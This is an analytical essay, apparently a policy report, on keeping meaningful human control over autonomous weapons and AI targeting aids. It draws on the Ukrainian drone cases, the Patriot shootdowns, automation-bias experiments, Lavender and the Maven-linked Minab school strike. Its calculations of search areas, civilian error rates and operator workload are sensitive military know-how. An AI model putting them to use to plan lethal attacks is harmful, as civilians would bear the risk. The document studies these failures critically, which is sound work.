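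The claim comes only from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones and may benefit from a story about how deadly they are. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. But the claim describes something Ukraine officially forbids, and Kokhanovskyy made it at an event hosted by a Ukrainian embassy, an unlikely place to invent such a story. Other officials there said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies.

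It is also unclear what the software could recognise. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) describes drones set to destroy anything in a given area. If this is literally true, the drones had almost no target profile. Even if the developers had trained the software to look for people and vehicles, civilians would have been hardly any safer, because neither category distinguishes civilians from soldiers.

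By the standards of Boulanin and colleagues, this attack was limited almost entirely by the choice of place. Battery life limited how long the drones could fly, but nobody could stop them. Limiting the place might be enough to protect civilians if there were none for kilometres around, but several hundred people were still living in Chasiv Yar in the spring of 2024. Even on a battlefield without civilians, the drones could have encountered a soldier who was surrendering or badly wounded.

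CNAS's principles are more permissive, because a person deliberately sent the drones into a limited area. But the principles also require commanders to act on evidence that a weapon is misbehaving and to investigate any unintended attack on civilians. A drone with no link may leave no video or operator logs, as Small Wars Journal points out, so a commander might never get that evidence. The later flight over the area found some of the dead but could not show whether any had raised their hands.

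It is also unclear how well the attack worked. The reported victims amount to about three targets for ten drones, and what the other drones did is unknown. One academic told New Scientist that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop. A single test is weak evidence for that, though Tom's Hardware's description of it as a one-off is consistent with his conclusion.

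### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

The operators of a Russian drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 had apparently given its software much less choice. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation into the attack. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator programs this kind of drone, a Molniya, to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. The drone stays on course by comparing the ground with stored images. As it arrives, its software looks for a type of object it can recognise and picks one to attack. In this case the objects were propane tanks, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

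The evidence is fairly detailed, but nearly all of it comes from one side in the war. About six drones flew together without transmitting any radio signals, and they carried cameras but no antennas. This suggests that nobody was steering them, but drones flying to fixed coordinates would look the same. The evidence that software chose the target comes from small Nvidia computers on board, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts say the code showed which types of object the drones would attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computers, but that doesn't show what the software did.

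The Times photographed the computers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) appropriately attributes to experts the belief that no human was in the loop.

The drone did not reach its target, whatever that was. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The reported cause of the deaths is therefore a navigation failure, which the calculation above would have left out because it counts only recognition errors. A pilot with a video link might have steered around the building, though piloted drones also crash.

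The limits on this drone's target, area and time were strict, but they didn't account for its surroundings. The operators had chosen one site, and the software was set to detect one type of object and selected a target only at the end of the flight. Under the US definition, the drone might count as semi-autonomous, because a person had arguably selected a specific group of targets, the propane tanks at that station. But there were homes beside the petrol station, and a propane explosion could have killed people even if the drone had flown perfectly. The station was also a civilian object unless it was serving the Ukrainian military, and limits on the software can't make a civilian object a lawful target.

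Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, asks who intended these deaths, since the operators had chosen a category of target, not a victim. Once a drone has lost contact, people can be liable only for what they did before launch. This is a serious problem when software searches a wide area, as it reportedly did near Bakhmut. It is less serious in Zaporizhzhia, where someone also decided to send explosives to a petrol station in a city. A court could judge that decision without knowing which tank the software picked.

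### How the limits fail

Even a carefully set limit can fail if the target moves between planning and impact. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank in the middle of a 2-square-kilometre box can leave it in under two minutes. If the munition takes ten minutes to arrive, the tank could be anywhere in about 79 square kilometres. TASM, an American anti-ship missile of the 1980s, handled this by searching everywhere the target ship could have reached since launch. On land, with three civilian heavy vehicles per square kilometre, searching all 79 square kilometres would cover about 236 of them and give a 91% chance of a mistake. The officer would do better to wait until the tank has parked, launch from closer, or have another drone follow it. Otherwise the munition may well search the box after the tank has left, when the danger to everyone else is greatest.

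Civilians also move during a search, as when residents return to an evacuated village to feed their animals or lorries drive through. If half of the 60 civilian vehicles in the full search area leave during the 40 minutes and others replace them, the munition could encounter 90, and the chance of a mistake rises to about 60%. An attacker can rarely put up fences or signs behind enemy lines, so limits on the surroundings are weakest where loitering munitions are most useful. Limiting the search time is more reliable. At the rate the example munition covers ground, it can search 2 square kilometres in four minutes, which leaves little time for other vehicles to arrive.

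If the enemy jams the link, the operator can no longer supervise the drone, and a search area that was acceptable with supervision may be too large. The approver can set an area that would be acceptable without supervision, or require the drone to break off when it loses the signal. Breaking off is also risky, because the drone may destroy itself above a house, or crash and leave live explosives on the ground. Meduza reports that some of the Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia failed to detonate. Ukraine's former defence minister says the country is also testing drones in Russian-occupied Crimea that select their own targets.

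Commanders can also undo a limit themselves. LOCAAS could search a larger area when its targets were close, because it had fuel left over, and a commander whose munition has found nothing may be tempted to use spare fuel to widen the search. Doubling the radius of the 2-square-kilometre search area increases it to 8 square kilometres, though the change looks small on a screen. The number of civilian vehicles in the area then rises from 6 to 24, and the chance of a mistake rises from 6% to 21%.

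Designers can set a maximum search area that the unit cannot change. The rules of use can also treat a wider search area as a new attack, which requires someone with the necessary authority to reassess the danger to civilians. If the unit can widen the area and neither safeguard is in place, the approver should judge the weapon by the largest area it can search.

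## Choosing when and how a person exercises control

Limits on a search leave open who decides on the attack, and when. People can exercise control by approving each attack, supervising the weapon and stopping it if necessary, setting the bounds of a mission before launch, or fixing the weapon's behaviour while designing it. The usual labels for a person's place in the loop describe only what the person can do around the time of the attack. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, wants the Pentagon to stop using these labels and to ask how, and to what extent, people keep control over the whole process.

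A person who decides late knows more about the situation but has less time to think. In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) expect that the best design will usually be to decide as much as possible beforehand and leave room for last-minute changes.

### Four points of decision

To approve an attack well, an operator must know what the vehicle is, what is around it and what the rest of the force knows about the area. The example munition's camera supplies only some of this information. Checking also takes perhaps 30 seconds, which rarely matters against a tank but may be too long for a ship's crew facing a missile. Approval fails when the operator lacks the time or information to refuse, and van Diggelen and colleagues warn that the operator may then become a scapegoat for bad design. In its 2025 article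 *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares asks whether approval means much if the operator cannot understand why an opaque neural network chose the target.

A supervisor with a veto has to know what the weapon is about to do early enough to stop it. Supervision doesn't delay the weapon unless its designers build in a wait. The main difference from approval is what happens if the person does nothing. A drone that needs approval holds its fire, but one with an abort button attacks. If the radio link is down 5% of the time, the first drone loses about 5% of its attacks, while the second makes about 5% of its attacks with nobody able to stop it, unless it breaks off when the signal fails. Even with a perfect link, time pressure and trust in the machine can turn supervision into rubber-stamping, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026),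 a report from the US advocacy group ARI.

An officer who sets a mission's bounds has to make a forecast. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before launching an autonomous weapon:

- its range, accuracy and explosive power, and whether civilians may be in the area
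- whether it can comply with the law on that battlefield
- whether the mission needs closer human supervision
- whether the staff could deactivate it immediately
- whether the enemy could tamper with its software or take it over
- how well its operators are trained

All this adds planning time but doesn't delay the attack itself. This approach fails if the situation changes after launch or if the general overestimates what the weapon can do. The legal scholar Mark Roorda thinks commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, whereas Asaro wants a person to decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control from a distance and in advance, but they doubt that commanders can answer all of Saxon's questions just because a procedure requires it.

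Designers choose the target profile, the fail-safe and how certain the software must be before it attacks. They may have years to think, and their choices don't have to slow the weapon down in battle. According to a Hoover Institution essay on autonomous weapons, people have the most control during political decisions and early development, and the least when the weapon is in use. But designers know the least about any particular attack, because they have to anticipate every place where an army might use the weapon during its service life. Any bad choice they make also affects every copy of the weapon.

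### The dispute over "control" and "judgment"

Diplomats disagree about whether rules should require human control or human judgment. The US government prefers "judgment". In a 2018 paper for the CCW, it argued that an operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment, only pressing a button by reflex to approve the strikes the weapon recommends. Horowitz and Paul Scharre, another American defence expert, had used a similar example to explain why control has to be "meaningful". So people on both sides of the dispute consider this operator's role inadequate.

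The opposite case is harder for the American wording. Suppose an officer studies a valley for a day, concludes that it contains no civilians, and launches the version of the example munition that has no radio link. The officer has exercised a lot of judgment, but if a bus then drives into the valley, nobody can stop the drone from attacking it. The American wording may not even exclude the operator who presses a button by reflex. ARI points out that Directive 3000.09 does not specify what counts as judgment, so an operator who has only scanned a recommendation could satisfy it.

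At the CCW experts' meeting in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). "Good faith" describes a person's state of mind, so an officer who honestly but wrongly believed the valley was empty could meet that part of the standard. "Care" presumably requires the officer to have checked. More than 70 states supported a binding standard that included the word "control".

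The United States objects that no single threshold suits every weapon and mission. A system that defends against drones may need less human input during an attack than a loitering munition in a city. That is a good reason to vary the requirement, but not to remove the word "control". One phrase that the other states supported, "context-appropriate human judgment and control", also allows for variation. The mandate that states adopted in November 2026 leaves the matter open, since Løvold describes the planned instrument as having no clear content.

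Deveraux (2026) would clarify the American standard by defining appropriate judgment throughout an engagement, instead of focusing too much on what an operator can do after activating the weapon. That would help address the problem of an operator who presses the button carelessly. But policy also has to cover what people can do after activation, as in the example of the bus in the valley.

### Two conditions for meaningful control

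Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer a test that works for both words. They start from a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with a severe phobia may fail the first requirement because even a good reason would not change what they do, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon and the people who use it as one decision-making system and derive two conditions for meaningful control over it.

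The *tracking* condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. For example, a system that meets the condition would detect children beside the target and act differently because they were there. A good record is not enough to show that a system meets the condition. In one experiment, software learned to distinguish photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow in the background, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

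An officer who sends out the example munition wants to destroy tanks that are still fighting. The munition responds only to armour, so it would also attack a tank whose crew was climbing out to surrender. Pressing a button by reflex also fails the tracking condition. If the operator would have approved the strike even with an ambulance in the picture, the approval does not depend on any relevant reason.

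Limiting the surroundings in which a weapon operates can help it meet this condition. Similarly, a self-driving car that handles cyclists badly may remain under control if it drives in a separate lane.

The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. They may have acted long before the effects occur. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash but is still responsible for it because they chose to drink.

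Suppose the munition's programmers know that it confuses muddy lorries with armoured vehicles, but assume commanders will allow for this. The commanders accept responsibility for every launch but have never heard of the problem. Nobody meets the tracing condition, although everyone has acted in good faith. Training the commanders on the munition's known errors could fix this.

Even a system that meets both conditions may do terrible things. An officer who knowingly uses an indiscriminate drone to massacre a village has control in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because control makes the officer clearly guilty without making the attack right. They leave open whose reasons count and how reliably the system must respond to them, so an approver still has to answer those questions for each use.

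### Designing a team of people and machines

Van Diggelen and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO turn meaningful control into a design method. Their basic rule is that people make all the moral decisions, meaning decisions that affect human values such as life, safety and privacy. Machines may only carry out those decisions.

Designers begin by studying the technology, the mission and the moral risks. They write scenarios that include things going wrong, and work out who decides what, when, and with what information. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians help them find where values conflict. The designers then choose "team design patterns", which are reusable ways of dividing tasks between people and machines. Van Diggelen and colleagues illustrate several with a surveillance drone, and the same patterns can apply to the example munition.

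| Pattern | Surveillance drone | Example munition |
|---|---|---|
| A person decides beforehand | The operator forbids low flights over civilians | An officer sets the area and lists protected sites |
| A person watches and takes over | The operator sees civilians and decides how high to fly | The operator sees civilians and aborts |
| A person decides beforehand and again at the last moment | The operator sets a rule, then reconsiders it on the spot | An officer sets the area, and an operator approves each strike |
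| The machine recognises a moral problem and a person decides | The drone detects civilians and asks what to do | The drone detects people near a tank and asks what to do |

After that, designers test the team in a laboratory and revise it. They measure whether people feel in control. Because that feeling can be mistaken, they also measure whether people had enough expertise, time and awareness to decide well, and whether those people later judge the team's decisions to have been ethical.

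In an early trial, eight soldiers walked on a treadmill through a virtual search-and-rescue mission with unarmed, dog-shaped robots. They wanted control, but some said they should not have to approve many of the robots' actions. They also felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers concluded that a later design should limit communication, perhaps by making more decisions beforehand, and should show where the robots are. At a workshop a week later, the soldiers added that missions rarely go to plan and that robots would need prepared instructions for likely changes. The trial was small, did not compare different designs and involved no decisions to attack, so it is better evidence of what soldiers would tolerate than of which arrangement would protect civilians.

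The basic rule is also hard to apply to the example munition. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that a person has already made, but van Diggelen and colleagues are less sure about a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain type of ship by its sound. They say there is no clear boundary, and that experts have to judge how much freedom the machine has in interpreting its orders. The example munition closely resembles the mine because it interprets "armoured vehicle" for itself.

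### Commanding a machine like a subordinate

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing meaningful human control with meaningful human command. The idea comes from "mission command", a practice of many Western armies in which a commander states a mission's purpose, intended result and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would treat machines in a similar way. They argue that constant supervision wastes a machine's speed and depends on a radio link that an enemy can attack.

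In one fictional example, an unmanned vehicle has to take a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route, putting concealment ahead of speed. The vehicle must report back if leaving the route adds more than 5% to the journey time. When a fallen tree blocks the track, the only acceptable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. It takes the detour anyway because the commander's main aim is to save the soldier. The commander approves this decision partway through the detour.

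Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, had earlier proposed a more detailed way to give orders in advance, called an *advance control directive*. It would resemble the document in which patients say what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. The directive would describe the weapon and the conditions it can work in, authorise particular missions, and record the legal rules, the commander's goals and acceptable risks, and who is responsible for what. The weapon would act within these terms without contacting anyone.

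The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and other experts, using simulations. The simulations could slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds, or speed up a long underwater patrol, so that a person could follow it. The commander would have to understand the weapon's reasoning, its weaknesses and the conditions that make it stop. Devitt compares this with informed consent. If the experts have misled the commander or left out important facts, signing the directive does not make the commander morally responsible.

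### Deciding at the design stage

In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues that the most important control comes even earlier. Soldiers might hear that a white van may be carrying explosives, and then see a white van. They may kill civilians if they attack, or miss a real threat if they hold fire. Any rule for deciding whether to attack has to balance these errors. Santoro thinks senior people should set that balance beforehand, based on doctrine and law, and designers should build it into the system. Otherwise it would vary with how tired or frightened each operator was.

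The example munition requires the same kind of choice. Suppose that on one setting it recognises 95% of tanks but mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for tanks. On a stricter setting, it recognises 80% of tanks and mistakes 0.1% of civilian vehicles for them. If it passes 60 heavy civilian vehicles, the stricter setting cuts the chance of at least one mistake from 45% to about 6%, but it misses 20% of tanks instead of 5%. Individual operators, each looking at one picture, cannot make that trade-off consistently across a whole army.

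Santoro would still have operators watch the system, but they would look for signs of general failure, such as a strange pattern of attacks, instead of reviewing each target. CNA (2018), a report from a US military research organisation, also warns against relying on the last decision, because people make mistakes there too. It recommends safeguards throughout targeting, policy and testing.

### When nobody foresaw the situation

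One objection to all these proposals is that nobody can foresee the situation in which a weapon will use force. Devitt quotes the Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations is reliable beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. Devitt also concedes that in medicine, advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because a patient's condition changes quickly and few conversations cover enough possibilities.

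Devitt answers that a machine can be limited to a few functions and cannot reconsider an order. That makes the weapon more predictable, but it can still meet unexpected situations on the battlefield. A directive could deal with some of these by requiring the weapon to stop in any situation the directive does not cover. This works if the weapon can detect the change, as it can when it loses its signal or flies into heavy snow. But if it mistakes a harvester for a tank, it detects nothing unusual, so the rule does not make it stop.

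Hepworth and colleagues concede that people may not be able to predict everything a machine will do. They want to guide its decisions with constraints and preferences so that it can handle events nobody planned for. The vehicle in their story does this well, but it is fictional and carries a patient. Suppose an officer orders the example munition to stop some tanks before they reach a bridge and to stay within an area of 2 square kilometres. The link fails and the tanks leave the area. A munition that made decisions like the vehicle might follow them to serve the officer's main aim, and end up above a village. In the story, the commander could approve the vehicle's detour while it was still happening, but approval after a strike would come too late. A machine can have some freedom to choose its route, but its limits on targets, area and time should hold even if the mission fails.

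Santoro replies to the objection by asking why a frightened operator with seconds to decide would do any better in a situation too new for a system trained on a lot of operational data. This point is strong when both have the same unclear picture of a white van, but weaker when the operator has information the system lacks, such as a colleague's radio message that refugees are using the road. A person can also understand a white flag on a tank without special training, while the example munition searches only for armour. More capable software might recognise the flag too, but someone would have to show that it does so reliably.

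The law creates another difficulty for Santoro, because proportionality depends on the particular attack. A tank about to overrun a field hospital matters more than one parked in a depot, and no designer can know which one the munition will find. Designers can set the highest error rate that anyone may accept, and the commander can choose a stricter setting for a particular mission. Santoro's monitors would also need a way to see the results of each strike. They might notice a problem after two bad strikes and cancel the next eight launches, but they could not stop a munition already in the air if it had no radio link.

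### Which point suits the example munition

Designers have to make some choices for every version of the munition, including its target profile, its largest possible search area and what it does when the signal fails. For this weapon, those choices are never enough, because designers cannot know who will be on a particular road on a given day. An officer must also set the area and time for each mission. The remaining choice is what people do after launch.

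| Setting | Human role after launch | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Near a town | An operator approves each attack and can abort until impact | The drone breaks off |
| Countryside with some traffic | The same | The drone breaks off |
| Mass attack by tanks, with civilians gone | Operators approve attacks if they can, otherwise a supervisor can stop all the drones | The drones break off unless the officer has judged the area safe without supervision |
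| Empty desert, with heavy jamming | None, so the officer decides everything before a short search for tanks that someone has just seen | There is no link to lose |

Approval suits the first two settings because it protects civilians and a 30-second delay rarely matters. In a mass attack, the delays add up. If 30 drones each find a vehicle at the same time, one operator who spends 30 seconds on each picture needs 15 minutes, and the tanks can travel 7.5 kilometres in that time. Five operators need three minutes. Given the preference for human control, the army should therefore try adding operators before it gives up approval. If it still cannot keep up, one supervisor could halt the whole group if civilians enter the area or drones attack the wrong things. This is close to the role Santoro describes, though the supervisor would probably miss many individual mistakes.

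In the desert, the officer relies entirely on what they know before launch. This is more defensible if the sighting is recent, the area is small, the search lasts only a few minutes, and there is good evidence that nobody lives or travels there. If the officer has only an old report that tanks might be somewhere in the area, they should not launch the munition until someone finds the tanks.

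## Checking whether the person can really intervene

Having an operator approve each attack protects civilians only if the operator notices when the software is wrong and refuses. Operators may lack time or information, face pressure from commanders to agree, or stop checking because the software is usually right. They then have control in name only, even though the design includes an approval step. Design documents describe only what a crew is allowed to do, so an assessor has to look at how the crew behaves.

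### How many munitions one operator can handle

If one operator must approve attacks by twenty munitions, and each munition sends a request every two minutes, the operator gets ten requests a minute and has six seconds for each. If a proper check takes 30 seconds, the operator can handle only two requests a minute, enough for at most four munitions. Twenty munitions would therefore need five operators.

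Even four munitions are too many if the requests arrive at random rather than at regular intervals, because a standard queueing formula then predicts a backlog that keeps growing. With three munitions, a request would wait an average of 45 seconds before the operator looked at it, and with two it would wait 15 seconds. By then, a moving tank may no longer be where the picture shows it.

An operator who falls behind can leave requests unanswered, which means missing chances to attack, or check each request less carefully. A commander will probably notice the missed chances before the less careful checking, and push for faster answers.

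ARI wants Congress to guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could get waivers, and urgent defences would be exempt. The operator with twenty munitions has six seconds per request, which would meet the five-second requirement. But ARI intends this only as a minimum, and an approver needs to know how long a proper check takes with the particular weapon.

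Quiet shifts can also make operators react too late, even if they have plenty of time on average. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, looks back on more than 35 years of work with the Patriot, an American air defence system. An army general once asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect people to stay highly alert for long periods when nothing happens.

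### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The general's question followed two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the US Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its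 flight path changed.

Misplaced trust was only part of the cause. The British inquiry also found that the computer's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, so it did not answer the battery's signal, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second way of identifying the aircraft. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, which left its crew with a poor picture of the airspace. A crew that doubted the computer would therefore have had few ways to check whether it was wrong.

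After this accident, commanders kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a launch. Hawley describes how this safeguard failed. Radio interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires by itself. The missile it fired looked for a target with its own seeker and found the F-18. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thinks this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. A person gave the order that led to the launch, but either did not know or did not remember that it would.

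The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's performance in the Iraq war and found that the system was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

Trust in the software that is sensible in one war can be dangerous in another, because the share of alarms that are false depends on how many friendly flights and real missiles there are. If the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, 41,000 flights produce about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, nearly a third of all alarms are then false, even though the software correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights. In the actual war, the two friendly aircraft made up 18%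 of Patriot's engagements, according to the U.S. Army Research Laboratory.

Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode. He concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army has since taught crews to question the system's classifications, but in 2017 Hawley reported that crews still made similar mistakes in tests when events departed from the script.

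### Experiments on automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested for it in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* with about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. The samples were representative of each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they covered only people in cities.

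Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and with parts of the aircraft hidden. After answering, they usually received a recommendation from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

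Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI system, the predicted chance of changing was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people who know a little about AI tend to overestimate how well they understand it. Participants were also more likely to change their answers in harder rounds, and less likely to if they had done well during practice.

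These percentages include people who switched to the right answer, so they measure reliance on advice rather than error. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer. These results are a good reason not to assume that a short introduction to AI will make operators careful, but they don't show how often trained operators would approve a wrong target.

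A newer experiment comes closer to that. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice themselves, cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8.3% of the time and the others about 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as practice scores. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser was well tested.

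Kahn and colleagues think military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The two surveys were also three years apart. The researchers report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds, but this figure is probably too high. The number of rounds they counted is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer and there was nothing to change.

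The operator of the example munition may do worse than the cadets did. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas the operator sees a picture that the software has already labelled as a tank. The cadets also weren't at the end of a long shift. A designer could copy the experiment by showing the operator the picture without a label, asking what it shows, and only then revealing the software's answer.

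Better software will not necessarily solve the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose software makes ten mistakes in 100 proposals and the operator catches eight, so two wrong strikes go ahead. If engineers reduce the mistakes to two, but the operator has stopped looking and misses both, two wrong strikes still go ahead.

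### Lavender in Gaza

Reports from the war in Gaza describe this kind of approval on a large scale. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to check that it was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

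The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues accept that Israel used Lavender to recommend targets. But they think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, citing a later Washington Post investigation. In their view, Israel's use of the system reflected the levels of confidence its commanders were willing to accept.

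If +972's figures are correct and apply to the whole list of 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved every name in about 206 hours. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the officers may have taken longer, but longer reviews would not show that they caught the mistakes. Commanders who accept a certain level of confidence decide roughly how many innocent people a list will contain, but someone still has to find out which names are wrong. Records of how long each review took and how many names the officers removed would settle much of the dispute, but outsiders do not have them.

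### Maven and the school in Minab

The decision-support system Maven lets a small US staff process far more targets than before. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in an American army corps used it to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 Iraq war.

When the war with Iran began in 2026, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That is an average of one every 86 seconds, though this was not the time spent on each target, because staff work in parallel and can prepare targets long before a war. If a proper check takes one analyst an hour, 1,000 targets need 125 analysts each working an eight-hour shift. Twenty analysts working 12 hours each would have about 14 minutes per target.

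On 28 February, the first day of the war, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Two officials told The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) that a preliminary US military investigation had found American forces responsible. The report put the number of dead at 175 or more, while a UN mission later counted 157. Most of the victims were children.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis cited by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had its own website. In *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, Chennamkulath (2026) says the basic problem was an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated.

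Accounts of how that record led to a strike rely mostly on unnamed officials, and they differ on the role of AI. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the error was probably human and that new technology was unlikely to have caused it. In July, three sources told CNN that staff had repeatedly ignored, for the sake of "expediency", warnings to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.

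In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed the strike on an Iranian school on outdated images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI (summarised in Erfan, 2026, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target (cited in EconoTimes, 2026, *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*).

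Palantir, which builds Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon could do much to resolve this by publishing its findings. Lawmakers say that the officer leading the review submitted a first version in April and that US Central Command held on to it, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. The Associated Press (2026) reported that the government had still not directly accepted blame in July, and Newsweek reported in late November that the findings were still unpublished.

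These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Failing to update the record was a human error. If Maven then recommended the site based on that record, its software may have passed the error on while working as Palantir intended. If CNN's sources are right that the targeting software warned people and they carried on anyway, automation bias alone cannot explain the strike.

David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a person made the final decision. That is plausible, but the person may not have been able to prevent the mistake. An officer who saw only the old record would have had no reason to refuse, however much time they had. They would have needed a recent image, or a rule that blocked approval until someone had answered the warning.

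A single disaster does not show whether Maven makes mistakes more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) looks at the system's early use in Somalia and was written for Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. It finds that civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it. The increase does not prove that Maven was the cause, since the war itself may have changed, but anyone who claims that the system protects civilians needs better evidence.

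### People also make mistakes without machines

Supporters of automation can reply that soldiers also kill the wrong people when no software is involved. Ramos (2026) describes an example in *We Shot the Wrong People*. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers.

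Ramos thinks software that compared the reports and pointed out contradictions might have changed the outcome. He would let machines inform such decisions but not make them. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that fighting on the ground requires judging people's intentions. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb, but software only compares the image with patterns it has learned.

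Ramos's own case is awkward for this argument because his judgment failed even though he had experienced soldiers and several sources of information. It supports keeping a person in charge for a different reason, because he immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his, which no machine can do. The case also shows that adding sources does not help much if they all share the same mistake.

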